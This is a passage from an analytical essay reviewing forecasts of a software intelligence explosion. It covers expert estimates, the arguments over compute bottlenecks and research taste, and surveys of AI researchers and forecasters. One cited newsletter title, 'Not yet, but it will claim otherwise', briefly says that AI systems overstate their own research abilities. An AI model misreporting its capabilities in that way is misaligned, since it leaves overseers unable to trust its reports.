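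All of these people also have very similar brains, and human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds. AI developers can change things that evolution and education cannot, such as the size of the network and its learning algorithm. If small differences in brains go with large differences in taste, larger design changes might produce much larger gains.

The distribution also shows no sign of a ceiling, since the best researchers are far ahead of the very good ones and do not cluster just below some maximum. Kokotajlo and Lifland appeal to Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the unknown part of a range is probably about as large as the known part. A population a thousand or a million times as large as today's might include someone with ten times the taste of today's best researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to go much further, by a factor of at least 1,000 at the limits of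 intelligence.

The argument up to this point is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because it consists of eight people's guesses about how fast hypothetical companies would move. Some of what they attributed to taste may be luck, greater access to chips, or knowledge that colleagues could learn. A few years at a leading company may also produce large differences between people who started with equal natural ability. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher had reached the limit of what any mind could do, and the argument only requires that limit to be well above that researcher's level.

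A high ceiling on taste does not imply the last step of the argument, that each improvement will come sooner than the one before. The ceiling shows how far taste could improve, but not how much research each improvement would take. Suppose there is room for ten doublings of research speed, a factor of about 1,000, and the first takes two months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the loop accelerates and all ten take about six and a half months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the loop does not accelerate, and the same ten doublings take more than four years.

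Differences between people don't show whether the loop accelerates either, because a company's best researcher did not get there through five years of the company improving a median one. Forecasters need to know how much research it takes to move an AI from the level of a median researcher to that of the best, and whether the next step of that size takes much more.

In the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland filled this gap with a guess of five human-only years. The AI Futures Model uses better evidence: how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on various other measures. With that evidence, Lifland's median case moved from an accelerating loop to a slowing one, although the argument for high headroom had not changed. P-Zero Research's evaluation is more relevant because it measures taste directly, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

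### Criticisms and replies

A common objection to the takeoff forecast uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. On this argument, if 10% of researchers' time goes to work that AI cannot accelerate, research can become at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. If running experiments takes up half of research time and never gets faster, an AI that chooses much better experiments can still more than double the rate of progress. They are right that the limit isn't fixed, but their reply makes the forecast depend even more on the AI's taste in experiments.

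Other critics think that AI progress depends more on computation than on researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland responded by citing their survey, in which better researchers made a large difference with the same chips, and the high salaries that companies pay their best staff. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argued that intelligence can speed up research in many small ways with a fixed supply of chips, and that these gains compound into a takeoff of about a year. But small gains also compound in a loop that is slowing down, so this doesn't answer the critics.

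The step from superhuman research to superintelligence in other fields has drawn more recent criticism. In the original forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that becoming superhuman at everything else would take about half as large a jump as the one from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, because many research skills would carry over. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Model keeps this assumption without evidence. Progress in other fields may need data that AI companies can collect only slowly, and evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't rule this out. The AI Futures Project itself calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. The criticism applies more to forecasts of superintelligence than to the software loop, which could accelerate even if AI remained mediocre at everything except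 AI research.

Another critic, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), divides taste into two skills in *AI Takeoff*. The first is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, and the second is telling whether a measured gain has any real value. AI can practice the first because the results come back quickly. The second is hard to supervise, so ronbodkin assumes that it improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year instead of 3. This moves the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from June 2027 to February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the result shows how much the forecast depends on applying one rate of improvement to every kind of judgment.

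*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that AI can complete in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. This is evidence against the scenario's dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo, grading their team's own predictions, also found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026. Naam's comparison is weaker evidence about the takeoff forecast, which begins only once a superhuman coder exists.

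The model has also erred in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate in November 2026. Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by then. The forecasters now put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They relied partly on simpler extrapolations and partly on the simulations that matched the new estimate. Those simulations are a small share of the model's runs, and the team has not yet worked out why the model underestimated the speedup.

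## Low estimates from Epoch AI authors and other skeptics

Several researchers who have worked at Epoch AI doubt that better research taste would make up for much of the shortage of chips in a software loop, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. They think software has improved largely because computation and data have grown, so AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of both. One of them, Ege Erdil, had worked on several of Epoch AI's estimates of software progress. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave about a 10% chance to a large software-driven acceleration within ten years.

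### Erdil's 10%

Erdil published the estimate on 26 April 2025. It is the probability of "algorithmic progress in AI accelerating tenfold" for at least a few consecutive months in the next decade, while the stock of computation no more than doubles.

This test measures speed, so a large one-time jump that later faded could pass it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the range for the initial speed of software progress gives about a 42% chance of a tenfold speedup at the start, whatever the value of r. A loop with a slow start and an r just above 1 could fail the test for years, even though it would count as a software intelligence explosion. The limit on chips is also fairly loose. Computation for AI experiments has recently grown three- to fourfold a year, doubling every six to eight months, so companies could keep buying chips at their usual pace through a few months of acceleration.

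The 10% is unconditional, unlike most of Davidson's figures. In the same essay, Erdil gave about a 30% chance that AI could do all remote work within ten years, and he didn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than other remote work. If full automation of AI research also has a 30% chance, and the acceleration can't happen without it, then the probability of the acceleration given full automation is about one third. Davidson and Houlden's 58% for r above 1 is almost six times the 10% figure but less than twice this conditional one.

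Much of the remaining difference is about when full automation will arrive. Erdil estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and asked when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. With exponential growth, it would take seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and his median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years. Someone who shared his doubts about the loop but gave full automation a 60% chance by 2035 would estimate 20% instead of 10%.

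He had three objections to the loop itself: a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, AI research needs experiments and data as well as thinking, and many software improvements work only at large scale. But he called them "not very strong" and thought an explosion was about as likely as not if they failed. His 10% estimate therefore implies at least a 20% chance that the objections fail, unless the acceleration could happen even if they hold.

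Nine days before the essay, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on a podcast with Patel, who introduced them as people who don't think an intelligence explosion is plausible, a stronger claim than a 10% chance in a decade. The episode's title, listed by Metacast as *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), is also more pessimistic than its guests were. Erdil's date for AI that could do literally all remote work was around 2045, and Besiroglu's was about five years earlier. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as Erdil's median for US economic growth above 5% a year. None of these dates is a forecast of a software intelligence explosion.

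### What other Epoch AI authors have said

Earlier in 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that a software-only intelligence explosion might be "about as likely as not" if AI research needed only researcher effort. They thought this assumption was probably wrong, and concluded that people should treat an explosion as unlikely by default.

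When Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu said, "Quite high, because you're conditioning on compute not being very large." There wouldn't be time to build many more chips by 2027, so AGI that early would mean that software had improved enormously. Besiroglu expected AGI much later, so his answer is compatible with a low unconditional probability.

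Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), replied to a commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter who thought it was obvious that computation for experiments would be a bottleneck. Ho said that what matters is how much the bottleneck changes the probability of a specific event, such as training efficiency improving more than 100,000-fold in less than a year. That is about 200 times Greenblatt's 500-fold threshold, although Greenblatt counts only the gain above trend. At Epoch AI's recent rate of sixfold a year, that gain would take more than six years. Ho gave no probability for this event.

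| Person | Date | Condition | Probability in their words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | April 2025 | None, but the event must happen within ten years | "~ 10%" |
| Erdil | April 2025 | His three objections fail | "about as likely as not" |
| Erdil and Barnett | Early 2025 | Researcher effort is the only input | "about as likely as not" |
| Erdil and Barnett | Early 2025 | None | "unlikely" |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | AGI arrives in 2027 | "Quite high" |

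These are personal views. By the time of the podcast, Erdil and Besiroglu had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The essays by Erdil, Barnett and Ho appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts the organisation does not necessarily endorse. *AI in 2030*, a formal Epoch AI report, names substantial automation of research as one of the most credible reasons that AI progress could depart from its current trends. That statement is consistent with either a low or a high probability, so it would be wrong to call 10% Epoch AI's estimate.

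### Whether AI research is like mathematics or like ordinary work

To show that research needs more than reasoning, Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do six of them through abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. They had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and again much of the work required physical presence or complicated use of software. They concluded that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job.

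Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research because they prepare tissue samples and handle toxic materials, while AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. Both jobs do require managing long projects, working with other people and dealing with confusing software.

Erdil made a more relevant argument to Patel, that an AI might do well on METR's tests of AI research ability without being a good researcher. The tests have to be short and self-contained, with a clear score, such as a model's error on a data set. Researchers at AI companies work in huge code bases from vague instructions, and much of their skill is in deciding what to try. A person who does well on the tests is probably a good researcher, because the skills go together in people, but they may not in AI. Besiroglu pointed out that the best model at competitive programming was not the most useful one for everyday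 coding.

Both explained this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for humans are easy for machines, and vice versa. Humans have had little time to evolve skill at chess or algebra, so machines can overtake them quickly. Perception, movement and the pursuit of goals in unfamiliar surroundings have evolved over far longer, which makes them harder for machines to match.

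Later events have weakened one piece of their evidence. Erdil said in April 2025 that no reasoning model had ever come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. In November 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) described GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but not to work as Patel's video editor. Moravec's paradox predicts this contrast. The disagreement is now mostly about whether AI research is more like mathematics or video editing.

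Patel argued that AI research is like mathematics because researchers can check so many of their results. When they train a language model, they measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen, and AI can work directly on improving that score. Patel also suggested measures that don't depend on any particular training method: how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

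Cindy Wu objected that choosing the measure is most of the work. A researcher has to turn a vague idea of ability into something a model can't cheat on, and a bad choice takes a lot of effort to fix later. Patel replied that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked well for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the methods proved useful elsewhere.

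These are good examples, but they are all ideas that succeeded. Researchers have tried many others that raised one score and did nothing else, and somebody had to recognise which were worth a large training run. Patel's argument makes it likely that AI can do much of AI research, but it's less convincing for the last few decisions, which could hold up full automation even if they take little of a researcher's time.

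Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) recommends dividing an AI researcher's job into much finer tasks than government surveys do and tracking what fraction AI can do. If AI still couldn't do the same few tasks year after year, Erdil and Barnett's argument would look much stronger.

### The cost of an AI researcher

Erdil also used Moravec's paradox to argue that the first AI workers will be slow and expensive. Computers are billions of times as fast as people at arithmetic, but he estimated that they are only about a thousand times as fast at translation and less than ten times as fast at the kind of online research that AI agents did in 2025. By this reasoning, computers' speed advantage will be smallest on the last tasks that AI learns to do. He guessed that automating all remote work would take at least as much computation as the brains of the people now doing it perform.

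A shortage of chips would limit automation across the whole economy much more than automation within one AI company. Erdil estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and that all of Nvidia's data center chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024. That is enough to match four million brains, far fewer than the world's workers. But a company with a tenth of those chips could run the equivalent of 400,000 people, and leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Even if each AI researcher needed ten times as much computation as a brain, the company could run 40,000 of them, still far more than the number of human researchers it has now. Erdil's argument is a reason to expect remote work in general to be automated slowly, but it doesn't show that AI companies would lack the chips to automate their own research.

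### Progress that depends on chips and data

The objection about experiments is the most important one. Besiroglu told Patel that ordinary software, such as programs for solving equations, has improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as computer hardware. AI software improved at a similar pace until researchers began training large neural networks. Computation for AI then grew much faster, and AI software improved much faster too. Most of the important algorithms also come from companies with many chips, and several, including the transformer, were ways to use those chips better.

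Patel replied that companies with fewer chips have sometimes won, as OpenAI did when it overtook Google DeepMind. Erdil said he would expect this if research needs both chips and good ideas, because a shortage of either can hold a company back. Patel also mentioned the survey in which AI researchers guessed how much having far less computation would slow them down. Erdil answered that one researcher with fewer chips can still learn from everyone else's experiments. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less computation.

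This was a fair answer, and it also limits what Besiroglu's evidence can show. Chips and software may have improved together because investors were paying for more chips and more researchers. If AI researchers couldn't get new chips, they would look for algorithms that make better use of the ones they had. Besiroglu acknowledged that the data on this question are poor. He wanted AI companies to publish what happens when they give different teams different amounts of computation, though he doubted that even this would settle the question.

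Erdil and Barnett looked to other industries for an estimate of the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 1 or higher, enough labor can always make up for a shortage of equipment, but below 1, the amount of equipment limits how far extra labor can raise output. One estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. At that value, unlimited labor would raise output only about fivefold if the two inputs started out equally important. Erdil and Barnett wrote that a software explosion with the same elasticity would end before software improved tenfold.

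Factories may be a misleading comparison, because a researcher can often replace a large experiment with a smaller or cleverer one, while a factory worker can't make steel without a furnace. Erdil and Barnett recognised this problem and wrote that they couldn't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more for AI research.

They also cited the history of programming, in which software libraries, and later AI coding tools, have automated much of a researcher's programming without a dramatic acceleration. But people who expect an explosion would also predict only modest gains while humans still do the rest of the job. Acceleration has also increased since early 2025, though the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic is still far below the tenfold speedup in Erdil's test.

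The objection about scale is that software efficiency may not be a single number. Erdil noted that many important innovations take large experiments to discover and are useless in small models. If so, past rates of software progress are a poor guide to a period when the supply of chips stops growing. Evidence that two such innovations produced most of the measured gains seems to support him, but readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about that work, drew opposite conclusions. One thought it made a software-only explosion unlikely, or at least slow. Another asked who could know what would happen after a third innovation of that kind. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r for this reason, so they agree with Erdil that the effect exists but disagree about its size.

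A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter cited data as a main reason not to expect a software-only intelligence explosion. The reader argued that by the time AI can automate AI research, companies will probably have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom training environments for every kind of office work, so the easy gains from better data would be gone.

Patel replies to this with an experiment he paid for. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering out bad text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. If AI can replace those researchers, it can do this work too.

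The experiment shows that better data doesn't require large numbers of human experts, at least for the first stage of training. It is weaker evidence about the expert-written tasks that companies buy for later stages, since those are not in public data sets. It also doesn't show how quickly the gains from filtering and synthetic text will run out, which was the reader's main point.

### Low probabilities alongside a measured r above 1

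A former Epoch AI researcher's 10% probability is hard to understand at first, because Epoch AI's own central estimates of r are above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does not treat experiments as a separate factor when it compares r with 1. Besiroglu told Patel that even under this assumption, the measurements did not make clear whether progress would accelerate or only stay exponential, which is the source of the table's "about as likely as not". Each further allowance for experiments and data lowers the probability.

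Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated from OpenAI's spending that the compute share is about two thirds. At that share, if only labor can grow, r falls to a third of its measured value, so the 1.4 for image recognition becomes about 0.47. Davidson's adjustment for more capable AI would double this to 0.93, and his adjustment for improvements after the main training run would raise it to 1.35, before any of his deductions. Erdil and Davidson can therefore accept the same measurement and still land on opposite sides of the threshold, because they disagree about how much experiments matter and how much a smarter AI researcher is worth.

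### The argument from economic value

Erdil and Barnett mainly argued that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work. They estimated that private and public research together account for about 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points of annual growth in US labor productivity. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so an AI system that could do any job would be worth more outside research.

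They expected a "general automation explosion" instead of a software one. AI would spread through the economy, the larger economy would produce more chips and data, and these would make better AI possible. Erdil thought this feedback quite plausible. When Patel imagined a city of robot factories in the desert, Erdil said he found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, though he thought even a city would be too small to supply itself efficiently.

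Erdil and Barnett may be right about where AI's value will come from, but this is weak evidence against a software loop. A few companies could automate their own research while the rest of the economy used AI for other things. Those companies also have a special reason to do so, because a better model makes every other use of AI more valuable. In a LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the essay's two authors agreed that AI would eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, and saw no conflict with the essay's thesis. The thesis is equally compatible with a software intelligence explosion. The case for a low probability has to rest on how hard it is to automate research and on research's need for chips and data.

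### Skeptics who give no number

Steve Newman, a software engineer best known for the program that became Google Docs, published *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* on LessWrong in 2023. He wrote it mainly because he kept meeting people who thought an explosion was inevitable. After reading Davidson's report with its 65% estimate, he wrote that their views were mostly compatible but that he expected AI to speed up research somewhat less.

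Some of his reasons concern the period when people and AI work together. Companies will need time to reorganise. The last human tasks may be ones that only senior researchers can do, so the junior staff whom AI replaces won't be able to help with them. Senior researchers who no longer do routine work might also lose touch with the details of their field. These delays would matter much less once AI did all the research, so they lower the chance of early automation more than they lower r.

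Newman points out that human data includes a great deal about how to think as well as a person, but nothing about how to think much better than one. Progress could therefore become harder at about the level where the software loop is supposed to take off. A commenter who worked at OpenAI disagreed, expecting research to go about ten times as fast when AGI first arrived and, as AI kept improving, a hundred or a thousand times as fast. Both views were guesses, and the mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence against a barrier at the human level, at least in fields where AI can check its own answers.

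Newman wrote that he could not quantify his view. His words would fit anything from perhaps 20% to a little below Davidson's 65%. It would be hard to reconcile 2% with views "mostly compatible" with Davidson's, or 90% with his title. He expected progress to be too slow in at least one respect. In 2023 he thought it unlikely that by 2027 AI would handle complex debugging and work lasting days or weeks well enough for practical use. Greenblatt found that by April 2026 agents could often do months of easily checked software work.

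In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, called it "very unlikely" that AI would speed up research first twofold and eventually a hundredfold within a few years, as in *AI 2027*. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10%, and US intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Either range would be a reasonable reading of Lambert, but only for very large speedups in the next few years. His words don't support any particular probability for a slower explosion in the 2030s.

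Lambert argues from his experience training models. He described the work as poking around in data, building intuitions and sometimes betting on a hunch. When his team built the model Tülu 3, a small synthetic data set meant to teach it to follow instructions unexpectedly improved its mathematics as well. He called this a lucky find and doubted that an AI trained to raise narrow scores would make many like it. He also doubted that AI companies would give billions of dollars' worth of computation to autonomous AI researchers when they never have enough for their next model.

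Lambert thought that rising benchmark scores exaggerated progress, because companies buy training data that looks almost identical to the tests. This was a sensible warning in 2025, but such training data can't explain how models solved open problems, which had no existing answers to imitate. He also saw no sign then that language models would become far stronger than people in a narrow field, as AlphaGo did in Go, though mathematics has since become a plausible example.

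The best reply to Lambert came from a reader who considered a rapid software-only explosion likely. The reader expected automated coding to make research only about three times as fast, less than the *AI 2027* forecast assumes. But the largest speedups in that forecast come only after AI beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts, and *AI 2027* already allows about five years of unaided human work to reach that point. Lambert could reasonably disagree with that number and say 20 or 50 years, but he hadn't given an estimate.

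Lambert suggested an observable sign of an explosion. If AI research accelerated itself, companies would put more and more of their chips into research, because no other use would pay as well. He expected a growing share to go to serving customers instead. This is useful to watch, but companies also need customers to pay for their chips, so a falling research share wouldn't rule out an explosion.

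Other skeptics accept rapid progress in AI but question its consequences. Tom Reed argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. AI might improve very quickly at whatever its developers can measure and much less at everything else, so Reed could be right even if r were well above 1. His view therefore implies no particular probability of a software intelligence explosion.

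The economics blog Noahpinion raised a related doubt, that AI now outperforms people on most mental tasks, yet the world looks much the same apart from a boom in data centers. Ramez Naam's comparison of *AI 2027* with real work at OpenAI and Google is more specific, but it also concerns progress to date. Before full automation, a world with r at 0.8 and one with r at 1.5 could look almost identical. The lack of an explosion in 2026 counts against forecasters who expected one by then, but only slightly against those who expect one after full automation. Neither writer's evidence could justify a probability estimate without a further argument about what happens once AI research is fully automated.

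### Who has changed their mind

Patel is the clearest example of someone who became less skeptical. In April 2025 he pressed Erdil and Besiroglu with the case for an explosion, but for more than a year afterward he argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would limit its usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* he still thought current AI was worse than people at almost everything, but he gave this less weight. He now expected AI that was good at the narrow job of machine learning research to make as much progress in one year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and so to produce the missing general abilities.

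Some Epoch AI authors remained cautious about the first step, automating AI R&D. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye published "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" in Epoch AI's newsletter, with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Their answer is about the present, so someone who expects full automation in 2028 could agree with it.

Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that the things that would change his mind included OpenAI reaching $500 billion in revenue and an AI that could download a newly released video game, with no guides to it in its training data, and play it to the end. In November 2026 Patel still listed the speed at which people master new games as one of the main differences between people and AI, so Besiroglu would have had little reason to revise his view based on the video game test. But that test measures general ability, and Patel argues that a software loop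 could start without that ability.

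## Surveys and forecasting panels

Most of the estimates discussed so far come from people who chose to write about an intelligence explosion and who probably have stronger views on it than the average AI researcher. Surveys also reach researchers who have never published a view. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked machine learning researchers the same three questions about an intelligence explosion in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

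### What machine learning researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey. The researchers invited about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to reply. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and about 300 answered each of the three on an intelligence explosion.

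Two of the three start from "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the median answers.

| Event after high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global technology improves dramatically faster (for example, tenfold) within two years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
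| The same within thirty years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions within two years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within thirty years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The third question asked respondents how likely they thought a short argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The 2016 shares are from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 shares from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

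| Answer | 2016 (232 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 (when 386 people answered) and 2023. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% chose one of the two highest answers. The share who chose one of the two lowest fell from 50% to 47%, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its probability band, the average was about 43% in 2016 and 44% in 2023.

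Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Their estimates of what would happen after it arrived did not change. If the 20% chance that technological progress then speeds up tenfold within two years is the same whenever high-level machine intelligence arrives, the 2023 answers imply about a 10% chance that it arrives by 2047 and the speedup follows. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth round in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon".

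### Two years or five, technology or AI

The difference in time allowed could explain most of the gap between the 20% chance of a tenfold speedup within two years and the "about even" answer on the argument. On a logarithmic time scale, a straight line from 20% at two years to 80% at thirty years passes through 40% at five years, which is at the edge of the "about even" band.

The word "could" probably raises the second answer too, since someone might accept that a loop could speed technology up tenfold and still doubt that it would. The starting points also differ, because the argument assumes that AI systems already do nearly all research, while high-level machine intelligence only has to be feasible. Companies might therefore spend much of the two years putting it to use.

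Smaller changes in wording have shifted these researchers' answers substantially. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Half the respondents named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate.

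None of the three questions holds the stock of chips fixed, and the first and third are about technology in general. An explosion in AI software could happen without speeding up most other technology, which also depends on factories, clinical trials and building permits. Technology could also speed up tenfold without any accelerating loop if companies put huge numbers of human-level AI workers into every field. Some respondents may have had this in mind, because the median for vastly superhuman AI within two years is half the median for faster technology, though different people answered the two questions.

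The two-year period may also start too late. High-level machine intelligence must be able to do physical work, and respondents expected it to be 17 years before AI could wire a new house. AI might take over AI research long before that, and a software intelligence explosion could then be over before the two years began.

Another question in the survey is more relevant to progress with a fixed stock of chips, although it doesn't mention an explosion. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. This gives some support to skeptics such as Erdil, who think software has advanced mainly because computation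 has. But respondents thought all five inputs mattered substantially, and so many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

### A threefold speedup before 2029

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a survey about AI progress that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on forecasting questions of all kinds. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, so they were not typical machine learning researchers.

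The event was a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress would have to average at least three times its 2018–2024 pace over the two years. If progress stayed at the old pace through 2027, it would have to run at five times that pace in 2028. If it stayed at the old pace until an explosion began in July 2028, it would have to run at nine times that pace for the rest of the year.

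| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. The experts may have already expected AI to reach that level, or thought too little time would remain before 2029. METR also asked about a stronger condition, in which a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Under that condition, the surveyed experts thought a threefold speedup more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

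That last condition is close to full automation of AI research, and the experts' answer is in line with Davidson and Houlden's 57% for three years of progress in one. But the two events differ, because METR counts growth in computation as well as better algorithms, and the fast progress must occur in a period ending before 2029.

Both groups thought that physical computation was unlikely to grow much faster than before and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up. They expected software to be the main cause if the event happened, so their answers are more relevant to a software loop than the AI Impacts medians are. However, a large one-time jump in speed would also count as the event, whatever the value of r.

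The groups were so small that replacing one or two participants could have moved either median a long way, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Despite a careful definition, participants pictured different events. The experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The experts' median probabilities for four extreme consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%.

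To decide whether two models built with different algorithms perform equally well, METR had to imagine a panel of experts judging their economic value. The judges of a prediction market on a software intelligence explosion would face the same problem, and would also have to work out how much of the progress would have happened without new chips. A market on a benchmark score or a company's revenue would be much easier to settle, but its price would mostly reflect how soon AI research might be automated and give little information about what happens afterwards.

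### Standing panels and their proxies

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel, usually called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute conducted in November and December 2025. The institute designed the survey around the idea that AI could speed up its own development, but the panelists forecast related quantities, not the explosion itself. The median expert expected that, by the end of 2030, leading AI companies' value per employee would rise about 40%, to $20 million, and the largest data centers would have 92 gigawatts of capacity, about 2.6 times the 2024 level.

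These numbers are modest for a world in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but they don't imply that the panelists thought an explosion was unlikely ever to happen. A forecaster who gave an explosion a 20% chance before 2030 would still base their median on the 80% of cases without one.

LEAP panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP* reported their answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would compress years of research into days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the panelists had answered a different question.

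Two experts could both answer 23% while holding different beliefs about AI. One might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. The other might be sure that progress would be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to wrongly call it rapid. Even a true probability for the rapid scenario would not give the probability of a software loop, because the scenario describes what AI can do but not how it gained those abilities.

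In the spring of 2026 the institute asked the panel when AGI might arrive, how fast AI would progress on METR's task-length benchmark, and what might help or block AGI (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). These questions bear mainly on when AI research might be automated.

### Interviews with researchers

Interviewers can ask people why they believe something, which is mostly impossible in a survey with fixed answers. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at a frontier AI company and four had left one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

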